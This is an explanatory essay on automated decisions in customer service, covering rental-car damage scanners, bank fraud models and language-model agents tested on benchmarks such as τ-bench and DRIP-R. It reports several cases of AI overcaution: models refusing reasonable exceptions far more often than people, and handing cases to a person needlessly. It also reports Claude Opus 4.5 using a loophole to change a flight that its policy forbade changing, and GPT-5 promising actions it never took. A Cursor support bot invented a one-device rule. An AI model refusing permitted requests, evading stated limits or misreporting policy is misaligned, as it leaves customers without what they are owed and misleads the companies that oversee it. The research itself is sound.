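A scanner wrongly charges a customer when it misses an existing scratch at pickup and detects it at return. If the two scans are independent, a scanner that detects 90% of scratches would wrongly charge 9% of the customers who collect an already scratched car, and one that detects half would wrongly charge 25%. In practice the scans are not fully independent, because a scratch that is hard to see once is probably hard to see again. But conditions can also differ between scans. The Washington Times (2025) describes a case at Fort Lauderdale in which the rental company Sixt had a close-up of the returning car but a darker, more distant picture of the departing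 car.

Couch-Friedman (2026), a consumer advocate who writes for the travel site The Points Guy, found that the false charges she investigated all followed this pattern. In one case, John Stachura rented a BMW from Sixt in Manchester, England, drove it 16 miles and received a bill for £1,659 (about $2,200). The scanner's pictures showed the same C-shaped scrape before and after the rental. Sixt still demanded payment for about two months and threatened to send the debt to collectors. It cancelled the charge after Couch-Friedman contacted an executive. Her cases come from people who asked for help, so they show how the mistake happens but not how often.

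Human review does not always catch such errors. *It's Not Just Hertz* (Ismail, 2025) reports that Sixt sent two customers bills with photographs from the start of their rentals, one marked "exit". Sixt says an employee checks what the scanner flags before the company bills anyone. It dropped both claims when the customers pointed out the dates. The scanner may have worked properly in these cases, and someone may have attached the wrong picture afterwards.

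Hertz has reported scanning more than 675,000 vehicles and finding no billable damage on over 97% of them, according to Mexico Business News' *Hertz Uses AI for Car Checks Amid Scrutiny and Disputes*. The figure doesn't show how many of the resulting bills were correct. If about 3% of the vehicles led to bills, that would be roughly 20,250 bills. If the scanner wrongly flagged just 1% of undamaged cars, about a third of those bills would be mistaken.

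Disputes are a poor measure of the true error rate, because Hertz gave customers a reason not to object. The Star reports that Kelly Rogers and her husband returned a minivan in Atlanta that neither they nor a Hertz employee thought was damaged. Hertz's app then charged them $195 for a dent, including $115 in fees, and Hertz offered to accept $130 if they paid within a day. A customer who pays for a nonexistent dent looks the same in the accounts as one who caused a real dent. The couple objected, and Hertz said it had reviewed the case and confirmed the dent.

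US senator Richard Blumenthal (2025) wrote to Hertz asking for the scanner's accuracy rate and the number of claims in which an employee's inspection had found no damage. Hertz does not appear to have published either figure. In 2026 the company told Fox News that it does not charge for damage invisible to the human eye and that it has improved customer support. Spokespeople for Hertz and Sixt also told Couch-Friedman that people oversee the scanners. Hertz's statement differs from its 2025 account, so either its practice has changed or it counts a review that happens only after a complaint as oversight.

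Some disputed charges involve real but tiny marks, such as the one-inch wheel scuff for which Hertz asked another customer to pay $440. An employee walking around a car will overlook many marks of that size or decide that they don't matter. A company that replaces the employee with a scanner can therefore enforce the same written policy much more strictly.

### Can software reconsider before it decides?

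An employee who saw Stachura's two photographs could have cancelled his bill within a minute. Alkhatib and Bernstein build a theory on how people and classifiers differ in handling new kinds of cases. They start from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's work on street-level bureaucrats, and they count customer service agents among them. Faced with a new kind of case, a street-level bureaucrat can ask what the policy is for and change their view of where its boundary lies before deciding. A classifier applies the boundary fixed in training. Developers can move that boundary only after a decision, and often only after someone has complained. Alkhatib and Bernstein call software that makes such decisions about people a street-level algorithm.

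Facebook banned nudity but exempted breastfeeding. Its moderators then had to decide whether the exemption covered a photograph in which the baby was not feeding, or one of an adult being breastfed. They discussed the reasons for the exemption before deciding. A classifier given either photograph removes it or leaves it up based on its training, without considering those reasons.

The history of that exemption also shows a weakness in the theory. Facebook introduced it after mothers protested in 2008 about the removal of their pictures, so an organisation that relied on people also changed its boundary only after making mistakes. People who can reconsider a rule do not always do so. Rite Aid's employees saw both photographs and had instructions to act only if they believed the match was correct. According to the FTC, when an alert told them to observe a customer or offer help, they recorded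 asking the customer to leave more often than observing them.

Retraining takes place after the decision, so it does not refute the theory, but it can limit the damage when many customers have the same problem and the company finds out. If a new payment app leads a bank to block 500 honest people in a week, their complaints can provide 500 corrected labels for the next version of the model. The fire victim provides only one, which will hardly change a model fitted to a million accounts, and by the time it is retrained he has already spent weeks without his money.

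A model that reasons before it decides is a more serious challenge, because people are no longer the only ones who can reconsider a boundary before a decision. In 2019 Alkhatib and Bernstein wrote that the most advanced AI systems could not reflect on the purpose of their tasks. Large language models can now work through a policy's purpose in writing before they answer. Suppose the bank gave one the notes attached to the forty payments, many of which say "so sorry about the house". The model could suggest that the payments were a collection and ask for the fire report before anyone froze the account.

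That helps only if the model receives the notes. If the bank gives it only *n* and *w*, it has the same information as the original formula. Its conclusion about one customer also doesn't affect how it treats the next unless the bank stores that conclusion, whereas an official remembers the last odd case and can apply the same reasoning again. Using the notes also creates a risk, because a criminal with forty stolen accounts can fake messages such as "so sorry about the house".

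## How language-model agents apply a written policy to cases it does not settle

A language-model agent at the shirt company in the earlier example would learn about the crushed parcel but would still need a basis for its decision. The company would probably give it the same written policy it gives new employees.

### From the policy to the refund

Before a customer writes anything, the company's software gives the model a text called the prompt. It contains the policy, instructions on how to talk to customers, and descriptions of the tools, which are small programs for tasks such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. The model then generates either a message to the customer or a request to run a tool. The software sends the message or runs the tool, then adds the customer's reply or the tool's result to the text, and the model continues from there.

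Suppose a customer writes that the sleeve of her new shirt was ripped when she opened the parcel. The agent looks up her order and finds that the $30 shirt arrived yesterday. A rule engine would test a condition, but the agent generates more text. If that text is a request to refund $30, the refund tool pays her. The policy influences what the model writes, but it cannot block a payment unless the programmers have also built a check into the tool. The software usually picks each word with some randomness, so another customer who sends the same message may get a refusal.

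*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) distinguishes what an agent does with the company's data from what it tells the customer, because the two can differ. In the paper's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes promised an action, received the customer's confirmation and then never called the tool to carry it out.

Cao and colleagues ran every task in τ-bench, a common test of customer service agents, four times. In this test, a second language model plays the customer of an imaginary airline or online shop. The agent receives a written policy and tools for a simulated database, and its score depends mainly on whether the database ends up as the test's writers expected. In the shop, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of runs. It succeeded in all four runs on only 58% of tasks, in none on 8%, and in some but not all on the remaining 34%.

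A failed run may be a needless refusal or a much more serious error. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) examined logs from the airline tasks and found that some agents had paid for flights with the wrong credit card.

### Refusing a reasonable exception

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues wrote ten scenarios, each with a policy and a request that breaks it, and six versions of each request, for sixty test questions in all. In one scenario, a friend wants flour for a birthday cake and sets a limit of $10, but the cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the version. In another, an airline customer whose fare allows no changes wants to fly home early to say goodbye to their father, who is leaving for a vacation in one version and for a hospice in another. Each of the 303 participants judged one randomly chosen version of every scenario, so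 about fifty people judged each version. The researchers put the same questions to thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

When the flour cost one cent too much, 92.3% of people bought it. When a family's income was one dollar above the limit for immediate food stamps, 79.1% approved them. People were stricter when a case was further outside the rule. Most would deliver a pizza to an address about 50 feet outside the delivery area, but 90.6% refused when the address was 15 miles outside it. The models mostly refused in both cases. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all sixty versions, and less often than Google's models, the most flexible of the models, in 48 of them.

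The researchers summarise these results as the average gap between a model's refusal rate and that of the participants. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a gap of 42.6 percentage points. A model that refused every request would have a gap equal to the share of requests that participants approved. If GPT-4o refused nearly everything, as the results suggest, participants approved a little over 40% of requests, and a model that always approved would have had a larger gap than GPT-4o.

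Asking a model to reason about its answer made little difference. When told to weigh the consequences of paying $10.01 for the flour, GPT-4o still refused, on the grounds that the friend might feel disrespected. When told to consider duties or virtues, it gave other justifications for the same answer. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for the smaller GPT-4o-mini only from 45.3 points to 40.6. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which were built to reason before answering, were also much stricter than people. A model that can reason about a rule's purpose may therefore still apply the rule literally.

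Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers continued GPT-4o's training on fifty participants' answers and reasons, and the gap fell to 15.9 points. The fine-tuned model almost always bought the flour at one cent over, with reasons such as "It's only a penny more". The examples averaged about 18 words, so the training set for one scenario was roughly 900 words, which a returns manager could write in a day.

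The size of the improvement is less certain than those two figures suggest. OpenAI's system rejected the training examples for half of the scenarios, so the 15.9-point figure covers five scenarios, while the 42.6-point figure covers all ten. The researchers also compared the model with the same group of people whose answers it had learned from. A better test was to train a model on one scenario and try it on the other nine, where the gap was 23.6 points for GPT-4o and 15.8 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, down from 37.4 for Gemini before training. The models' refusals still followed the pattern of people's refusals, which showed that they had not simply learned to approve more requests.

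DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that training on people's explanations, and not only on their yes-or-no answers, was critical. This holds for GPT-4o, which differed from people by 29.3 points after training on yes-or-no answers alone. But Gemini came slightly closer to people when trained on those answers alone (a gap of 16.2 points) than when trained on explanations (21.9 points), so the conclusion may not apply to other models.

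The participants were members of the public, and the researchers acknowledge that trained staff might keep closer to a policy. Nobody in the study lost money by approving a return. The questions allowed only a yes or a no, whereas a good shop assistant might ask for a photograph or offer another shirt. The prompt also did not specify whether the employee had any discretion. People may have assumed the employee had some, as many shop assistants do, while the models may have defaulted to none. In that case, part of the gap would come from the lack of an instruction that a company could easily add.

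All of the models date from 2024 or 2025, and later models may behave differently. One model from late 2025 already did something more inventive instead of simply refusing.

### A permitted route to a forbidden change

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and tested it on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The test's fictional airline does not let passengers change basic economy flights. In one task, a distressed customer asks for such a change, and the expected response is a refusal.

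Opus 4.5 found that the policy allows every passenger to change cabin, and allows flight changes in every cabin except the customer's. It therefore upgraded the customer and then changed the flights. The policy permitted each step, so the model made no exception to it, but the test counted this as a failure.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presents the solution as insightful and legitimate. In a later article on testing agents, the company's engineers wrote that the model had "failed" the test as written but found a better answer for the customer. The model's system card, a technical report published with it, is more guarded. Passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.5* describe the solution as a loophole, along with a second method in which the model cancelled a booking and made a new one. Anthropic thought that the behaviour came from something like empathy for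 customers in difficulty. It stopped when the company added wording to the policy to rule out every way of making a change.

Whether the airline should object depends on the purpose of its rule. Suppose the rule exists to make people pay for flexibility. If the upgrade costs as much as a flexible ticket would have, the airline has been paid for the flexibility and the customer has got home. If the upgrade costs $20, anyone who talks to the agent can buy the cheapest fare and make it flexible later, and the airline loses the income that the rule protected. A real airline could look up the price difference and decide, but the imaginary one has no commercial aims beyond its written policy, so nothing shows which answer it would have wanted.

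### What the policy leaves open

The cabin upgrade exposed a policy gap, a point where a written policy is silent, ambiguous or contradictory, so more than one action is defensible. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) looked for gaps in two τ²-bench policies, the airline's and the online shop's, by checking whether each clause covers the situation, handles borderline cases and fits with the other clauses, and whether it depends on unstated assumptions. Cao found five categories of gap, illustrated below with examples from the airline's policy.

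| Kind of gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | Any clause on the situation | Whether a passenger may cancel and rebook to obtain a change that the policy forbids |
| Silence on an edge case | A boundary within a topic that a clause covers | Whether a delayed passenger who keeps the booking can receive compensation |
| Conflicting clauses | A way to choose between two clear rules | Whether the insurance conditions restrict cancellations or only refunds |
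| Implicit precondition | The definition of a term | When the "last 24 hours" for free cancellation begin |
| Compositional ambiguity | Permission to perform allowed steps in sequence | Whether a cabin upgrade makes a basic economy flight changeable |

Cao counted 17 gaps, 15 in the airline's policy and two in the shop's. None is a conflict between clauses. The only possible conflict was the insurance example, which Cao left out of the count because the test's expected answer was wrong on any reading of the policy.

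Cao then examined 1,968 conversations in which GPT-5, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 acted as agents. Policy gaps affected seven of the 50 airline tasks and none of the 114 shop tasks.

One airline task shows how a few words in a policy can affect the outcome. A passenger complains about a delay but does not want to change or cancel the booking. The policy lets an agent offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The test's writers treated the change as optional and expected the agent to issue a $150 certificate. None of the twelve runs passed. GPT-5 withheld the certificate in three of its four runs because the passenger had changed nothing. In the fourth, it changed the flights to meet the condition and issued the expected $150 certificate, but scored zero because the test's writers expected the flights to stay the same.

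The benchmark's maintainers later revised the task for τ³-bench, the next version. They left the policy unchanged but changed the expected result so that the passenger receives no certificate, the answer for which GPT-5 had scored zero in three runs.

On the seven affected tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1% of runs, compared with 64.5% on the others. Cao takes this as evidence that gaps in the policy cause failures, since the best model's success rate should drop least if the tasks were merely difficult. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the affected tasks all had at least one failed run, which by itself lowers their average. The other two models also did only about five points worse on them, a difference that could be chance with 28 runs per model. The individual conversations support the argument better. On the cabin upgrade, for instance, GPT-5 and Mistral told a customer that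 an upgrade was the way to change his flight, while Kimi told him that the ban still applied after an upgrade.

Cao proposes that gaps in the shop's policy did no damage because of the shop's tools. The policy does not settle whether a customer can cancel an order after changing its contents. But once an agent changes an order, it loses its "pending" status and the tools reject any further change, so the agent has no choice to make. The airline's tools restrict agents much less, and its policy warns that the software does not check who is eligible for cancellation or compensation. Cao suggests that gaps cause trouble when a policy is too complicated to build into the tools. But Cao had only two policies to compare, and the airline's was both more complicated and less protected by its tools, so Cao could not separate the effects of these two differences.

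A check inside a tool is in effect a small rule engine behind the agent. It makes decisions uniform, but it cannot make exceptions for cases its designers did not anticipate. If the check blocks a second change to an order, a customer who changed hers to the wrong size cannot have it corrected, even if the agent understands the mistake and tries to help.

Cao prefers to fix the policy itself. For the cabin upgrade, one added sentence would be enough: the agent should not suggest an upgrade as a way around the ban unless the customer asks for it. The maintainers of τ³-bench instead rewrote the customers' instructions, so that one customer asks for an upgrade and another refuses to have one. Cao's sentence would produce both of the resulting answers, so they do not really contradict each other, although Cao describes them as opposite positions on the same clause. But an agent that reads only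 the policy still cannot know that rule, because the policy does not include it.

### Deciding like cases differently

The policies in τ²-bench are short and were written for a test. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Amazon's published return policy. That policy requires most items to be in "original or unused condition" but does not define the phrase, so it would not settle the case of the torn shirt either. It also prohibits customers from putting items from different orders in the same parcel, but does not give the consequence for doing so.

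The researchers prepared 40 return requests that the policy does not settle and paired each with ten invented customers, for 400 scenarios. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B each acted as the agent, while GPT-4o-mini played the customer. A conversation could end with a full refund, a partial refund, a gift card, a replacement, a refusal, a transfer to a person or the customer giving up.

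All four models reached the same result in only 4.2% of the scenarios. In 13.3%, each reached a different one. Some disagreement is inevitable with seven possible results, so it helps to compare these figures with chance. Across all conversations, 34% ended in a full refund, 18% in a refusal, 16% in a transfer, 13% in a partial refund and the rest in other ways. If four agents picked results at random in those proportions, the probability that all four would agree is:

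0.34⁴ + 0.18⁴ + 0.16⁴ + 0.13⁴ + … ≈ 1.5%

The models therefore agreed only slightly more often than random choice would produce. By the same calculation, two agents choosing at random would agree about 20% of the time. On a smaller sample of 98 scenarios, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed 21.1% of the time, although the same company made both. The comparison is rough because each model chooses some results more often than others.

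Results also varied between runs of the same model. When the researchers repeated those 98 scenarios, two runs of GPT-4.1 gave the same result 69.5% of the time, compared with 34.2% for GPT-5 and 28.6% for gpt-oss-120b. A customer who disliked GPT-5's decision could often have got a different one by starting a new conversation. Part of this variation comes from the simulated customer, whose messages also differed between runs. Real customers also word their complaints differently, so a company would see that variation too.

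These results do not show that people would be more consistent. For ten of the tasks, two people who saw only the request and the policy marked which results they considered plausible, and they disagreed substantially. Cao points out that staff know their organisation and can ask a supervisor when a clause is unclear. Neither the two people nor the models had these advantages.

Some of the variation followed the simulated customer's personality, which should have no bearing on a refund. Borkakoty and colleagues found that outcomes leaned towards the customer's interests when the customer was extraverted or neurotic, and towards the company's when the customer was agreeable. These effects were very small, with correlations of about 0.1 or less. The agent's instructions mattered more. With all four models, agents told to be direct refused refunds most often, and agents told to be very helpful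 refused least often. A manager who edits the agent's tone may therefore change the refund rate without meaning to.

When the researchers added a definite rule for each ambiguity in 80 of the scenarios, the agents' scores for following the policy rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale. Adding strict constraints on the result worked less well, because the agent sometimes had to announce a decision that contradicted its own reasoning. Another language model, GPT-5.4, gave these scores. When people scored a sample of the conversations, two annotators chose the same number only 23% of the time, so a rise of 0.26 is modest evidence that clearer wording helped. The scores also measure how well an agent justified its decision, so they do not show whether the four models agreed more often once the policy was clear.

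### Inventing a policy

An agent can also fill a gap with a rule the company never wrote. A language model generates text that is likely to follow the text before it. A confident statement of company policy is often a likely reply to a customer's question, and the model can generate one even if no such policy exists.

In April 2025, users of Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them wrote to customer support, and an AI system signing as "Sam" replied that a subscription covered only one device, as a security feature. The company had no such rule. The reply spread on Reddit and Hacker News, where programmers who routinely work on several machines said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised and wrote that customers could use as many machines as they liked. He said a recent change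 to login security might have caused the problem. The company refunded the user and promised to label AI replies in its support emails.

The user had reported a software fault, and an honest reply would have been that support did not know the cause. The invented rule made the fault look deliberate, and few people report a bug that they believe is a policy. When a rule engine gives a bad result, a programmer can find the rule responsible and change it, but Cursor had no such rule to correct. The company learned what its software had told a customer because the customer posted it in public.

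Cao and colleagues measured how often agents misstate policy in τ-bench. They counted a conversation as accurate only if everything the agent told the customer about the policy matched the written text. GPT-5, the best of the three models, met that standard in 83% of shop conversations and 88% of airline conversations, while Mistral Large 3 met it in 66% and 49%. The errors range from loose paraphrase to invention, so if the scoring is correct, the share of conversations that failed is an upper limit on how often these agents made up a policy.

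GPT-5 scored the conversations, including its own. The researchers checked 150 of its assessments by hand and confirmed 89.3% of them. They also read all 131 airline conversations in which the agent reached the expected result but GPT-5 found a violation along the way, and they agreed with GPT-5 in about 94% of them. This second check covered only conversations GPT-5 had flagged, so the real rate could be higher if GPT-5 missed some misstatements.

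A test that checks only the final database misses errors such as false statements about policy, invented prices and forbidden actions. About 27% of GPT-5's successful runs, and more than three quarters of Mistral's, involved at least one such violation. A misled customer may still get the right refund, but a customer who is wrongly told that sale items can't be returned may just leave, and the database would then show no return and no complaint. Some customers do pursue such errors, but they have to discover them first. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds.

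### The case for a strict agent

An agent that makes exceptions for good reasons may also make them when customers lie. Cao found an example in the airline tests, where a passenger with regular membership claimed to have Gold membership. Mistral Large 3 accepted the claim and offered compensation in two of its four runs.

How lenient a company should be depends on how many customers lie. Suppose that a false claim costs the shirt company $30 and that refusing an honest customer costs it $60 in future sales. By the reasoning that set the bank's threshold for blocking accounts, accepting claims without proof pays as long as fewer than 60 / (60 + 30), or two thirds, of them are false. If one claim in ten is false, the company should accept them all. But the share of false claims can rise if somebody posts online the exact message that obtains a refund, because more people will send it and the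 same agent will answer them all. A shop assistant who heard the same story four times in a morning might become suspicious, but an agent usually starts each conversation with no record of the others, so it cannot notice the repetition.

This is a good reason not to let an agent believe everything, but not a reason to make it refuse every exception. In the Gold membership case, the passenger's real status was in the database. The agent needed to trust the record over the claim, and it could have done so while still reading the policy flexibly. A customer with a torn shirt can send a photograph of it beside the crushed parcel. This is weaker proof than a database record because people can fake photographs, but the company can also limit its losses by having the refund tool reject a second unproven claim from the same account within a year.

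The exception experiments cannot show whether a more flexible agent would be easier to deceive, because their questions stated as fact that the shirt was torn when it arrived. Neither the participants nor the fine-tuned models had to decide whether to believe the customer, so the models learned how people respond when the customer's account is true. To find out how much leniency helps dishonest customers, researchers would have to test the same models in conversations with both honest and dishonest customers who can keep arguing.

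DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strictness is sometimes better, for example when an exception would have serious legal consequences or affect many other people. A bank's identity checks are plausibly such a case. Going one cent over the limit for a bag of flour is at the other extreme, because only the friend who wants the cake could object.

Applying a policy strictly helps less when the policy has a gap than when it sets a clear limit. An agent can apply a $10 limit strictly because anyone can tell whether a price exceeds it. But if the policy requires a returned shirt to be "unused" and the customer has tried it on once, the agent has to choose a definition of "unused" whether it grants or refuses the refund. The company may have meant to let customers try shirts on, so refusing is not necessarily the cautious reading, even though it costs the company less that day.

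## How a system can recognise such a case and hand it to a person

An agent that cannot settle what "unused" means can pass the case to an employee instead of granting or refusing the refund itself. This handover, often called escalation, costs money and makes the customer wait, so a company does not want to fill the queue with cases that software would have settled correctly. But a system that escalates too little leaves customers with wrong decisions.

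### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose that an employee's review of a refund request costs $6 and a wrong decision costs the company $60. If the software is right with probability *p*, letting it decide costs the company (1 − *p*) × $60 on average. That is no more than $6 as long as *p* is at least 0.90. In general, the software should decide alone if:

*p* ≥ 1 − (cost of review / cost of error)

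C.K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, set out this rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). The threshold depends on whose losses count, as did the airline's choice about writing one more rule. If a wrong refusal also costs the customer $240, an error costs $300 in all and the threshold rises to 0.98. But if waiting for a review also costs each customer $9, a review costs $15 in all and the threshold falls to 0.95.

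Machine learning researchers call the general method selective classification. The program answers only when its score passes a threshold, and its designers measure the share of cases it answers and its error rate on those. The table below applies this to an invented company with 1,000 refund requests a day. The program scores 600 of them at 0.99, 200 at 0.95, 120 at 0.85 and 80 at 0.60, and the scores are accurate on average. The last column includes the $240 that customers lose on each mistake but nothing for the time they spend waiting.

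| Threshold | Decided by software | Wrong decisions among them | Cost to the company | Cost to company and customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 66 | $3,960 | $19,800 |
| 0.80 | 920 | 34 | $2,520 | $10,680 |
| 0.90 | 800 | 16 | $2,160 | $6,000 |
| 0.98 | 600 | 6 | $2,760 | $4,200 |

The company does best at 0.90. If customers' losses are also counted, 0.98 is better, but it raises the number of reviews from 200 to 400 a day.

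*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) showed how to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a stated limit with high probability. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method could guarantee an error rate of 2% while the program still answered for almost 60% of the pictures. An answer counted as correct if the true label was among the program's five best guesses. The guarantee holds only if new pictures come from the same source as those used to set the threshold.

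### Requests that match nothing on the list

Many chatbots sort each message into one of a fixed list of requests, such as "start a return" or "find my parcel". If the list has no category for other messages, the chatbot puts them in one of the existing categories anyway. Recognising messages that belong to no category is called out-of-scope detection. Designers can require a minimum score before a category is assigned, train "none of these" as an extra category, or screen messages with a separate classifier first. Larson and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, built a test with 150 kinds of request and a set of messages that fit none of them. The classifiers they tested sorted the 150 kinds of request well but were poor at recognising messages that fit none.

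Even a perfect detector would miss many unanticipated cases. For example, "My shirt arrived torn and I want to send it back" belongs under "start a return", but a problem arises later, when the system checks the shirt's condition against the returns policy.

A language model can write that it does not know, but its training may discourage this. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing improves a model's score. They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question and deducting points for mistakes, which amounts to scoring by Chow's rule. With a threshold of 0.90, a correct answer would gain one point and a wrong one would lose nine, so guessing would raise the expected score only if the answer were more than 90% likely to be right.

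A company can also run a model several times and hand the case to a person if the answers differ. In the tests with Amazon's return policy described earlier, two runs of GPT-5 reached different results about two thirds of the time, so this method would have sent most of those unclear requests to staff. It would not have caught GPT-4o's strict refusals, because repeated runs would mostly have given the same answer.

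### When the reviewer does no better

The simple form of Chow's rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. Suppose the software is right on 80% of torn-shirt claims. Since 0.80 is below the threshold of 0.90, the rule sends them all to review. But a reviewer who sees only an order number and a "no" in the condition box may be right only 82% of the time. Each review then prevents an average of 2% × $60 = $1.20 in losses and costs $6. If the reviewer also sees a photograph of the parcel and is right 95% of the time, each review prevents an average of $9 in losses, which is more than it costs.

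Methods for learning to defer train a system to compare its own chance of being right with a person's. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) trained a model that could pass a case to a second decision-maker and took that person's errors and biases into account. If reviewers are harsher on one group of customers, for example, the model can learn to keep more of that group's cases. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed how to train the classifier and the handover decision together from a sample of the expert's past decisions. If a review costs nothing, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is more likely than the classifier to be right about that case.

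These methods suit a company with thousands of similar cases that both software and staff have judged. A collection for a fire victim gives them little to learn from, because the staff may have seen only one such case.

### High confidence in unfamiliar cases

All these methods depend on an estimate of how likely the software is to be right, and that estimate is least reliable for unfamiliar cases. The bank's model gave the man whose house burned down a 99% probability of being a criminal. Under Chow's rule, with a threshold of 0.90 or 0.98, the software could freeze his account without asking anyone.

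Checking the scores against past results might not expose the problem. Of the 600 requests in the table with a score of 0.99, the software gets six wrong, as the score implies. Five of those six could come from customers in situations the designers never considered. The score would still be accurate on average, and none of the thresholds in the table would catch those five.

A bank can add a separate check that measures how far a record is from those in the training data and also gives some warning of distribution shift. If no account in the training data had more than fifteen new payers in two days, an account with forty would trigger a review, and the fire victim would have been spared. The check would not help the airline passenger who travelled by coach. Her record is identical to that of someone who overslept, so no calculation on the record can tell them apart.

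Language-model agents have more information to work with, but they also make assumptions about what they have not been told. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested models from late 2025 as customer service agents for an invented bank with about 700 internal documents. Two of the 97 tasks checked whether the agent would admit that information was missing. When the researchers removed the documents, the agents still passed about 2% of tasks, which the researchers attribute to those two. With the documents available, the agents often assumed too much. For example, when a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents considered only credit cards and did not check the other accounts. Inefficient searches and assumptions of this kind together accounted for roughly 23% of failures. Agents may therefore be better at recognising that they have no information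 than that they have only some of it.

### Signals that do not depend on confidence

A company can have staff review a random sample of the decisions that the software was sure about. Reviewing 2% of the 600 high-scoring requests means 12 reviews a day, at a cost of $72. If the software wrongly refuses five customers a day whose situations nobody anticipated, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them within 30 days is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. The company can learn from the sample that such customers exist, but about 147 of the 150 still get the wrong decision that month. Reviewers who look only at the record will probably confirm the refusal, so they also need to look beyond it, for instance by telephoning the customer.

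A system can hand a case to a person, whatever the score, when the customer asks for one, when the customer contacts the company for the third time about the same order, or when the company cannot undo the next step, such as reselling a passenger's seat or reporting a customer to the police. An agent usually cannot count the contacts itself, so another system has to count them.

Customers can also ask for a person to review their case, which would let the airline find its twenty coach passengers without checking all 10,000 no-shows. Suppose it sends each no-show a message before it cancels the return flight: "Our records show that you did not travel. Reply if this is wrong." If 100 people reply and 18 of them came by coach, reviewing the replies at $25 each costs $2,500. The reviews prevent $11,700 in losses to the airline and the passengers together, but only $900 of that is the airline's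 own, so the airline still has little reason to send the message.

A company can write such triggers into an agent's prompt or check for them with separate software. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) describes a method that turns a written policy into narrow questions for small language models and combines the answers with ordinary code. Code can count exactly how many times a customer has asked for a person, which a model reading a long conversation has to estimate. One of the paper's four test sets, Escalation, contains 371 conversations in which the correct verdict depends on several messages together. Across the four sets, the method was the most accurate in most settings and its verdicts barely changed between runs, while reasoning models reversed a substantial share of theirs. Both researchers work for a company, Plurai, so independent tests would be useful. The method enforces only what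 the policy contains, so somebody has to think of each trigger first.

### Handovers by language-model agents

*τ-Knowledge* limits when the agent at its invented bank can transfer a customer to a person. If the agent cannot resolve an issue, it should ask whether the customer wants to speak to a person, but only when it is sure that it has no available action. If it can handle the issue and the customer still asks for a person, it should explain that it can help and try to do so. It may transfer the customer after the fourth request. The bank's documents can override these defaults for particular situations.

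The rule prevents needless handovers, but it depends on the agent correctly identifying the issues it can handle. The best combination of model and search method in the test completed 25.5% of the tasks. Even when Shi and colleagues gave the models the documents they needed, the best one completed 39.7%. Newer models may do much better, but an agent with these results would often offer to help a customer and then fail. The rule also favours persistent customers. If 30% of people gave up after each refusal, 34% would make a fourth request.

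*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested handovers more directly, on 20 models, including several released this autumn. Its 132 customer service cases are based on an existing set of company guidelines. The agent must escalate in 34 cases and approve or refuse by rule in 71, and the others test matters such as checking the customer's identity. A language model played each customer in nine ways, one without a particular character and eight as different types of people, such as one who gives up early and one who wants reasons. A conversation counted as complete only if the agent looked up the necessary facts, made the right decision and ended the case as the policy required.

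In one case, the policy allowed the agent to reinstate a customer's service and then required it to close the case. Seventeen of the 20 models reinstated the service correctly but then transferred the customer to a manager, who had nothing left to decide.

A completion score does not separate missed handovers from needless ones, but it sets an upper limit on how common each can be. Google's Gemini 3.8 had the highest score, 94.15%, so it failed in 5.85% of cases. The policy required escalation in 25.8% of cases. If all of Gemini's failures were missed handovers, it missed at most about 23% of the required ones. If all were needless handovers, it made them in at most about 8% of the remaining cases. The limits are less informative for a typical model. The 14 models in the main comparison failed on average in 27.5% of conversations with the ordinary customer. That is more than the share of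 cases requiring escalation, so a model with that failure rate could in principle have missed every required handover.

The tests with Amazon's return policy do not provide a better figure. The policy did not settle those requests, so nobody can count how many of the transfers were unnecessary.

Completion rates varied with the customer's behaviour. The average fell from 72.5% to 65.3% when customers gave up before the agent had finished. It fell to 65.1% when customers asked for the reason behind a decision, which sometimes led the agent to escalate a case it should have closed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 94.7% of conversations with customers who doubted their own memory, but only 72.0% with customers who wanted reasons. Agents seem to treat a request for an explanation as a request for a manager. Often the customer only wants to know the rule, though the woman with the torn shirt would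 probably start with the same question.

Customers who doubted a fact wanted the agent to check it against the account or order record. Agents scored only 37 out of 100 for doing this when asked, although these customers' conversations had the highest completion rate. An agent can therefore complete a case correctly under the policy while ignoring a direct warning that the record may be wrong. Ignoring the warning did little harm in this test because the record was usually right, but the coach passenger would have lost her flight.

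Deng and colleagues chose their cases partly because customers could influence the result. In a pilot with one model, customers' behaviour affected the result only if the policy let the agent offer a manager after a refusal, so most of the cases about approving or refusing include that offer. The figures describe these cases and not customer service in general.

### Why customers avoid the chatbot

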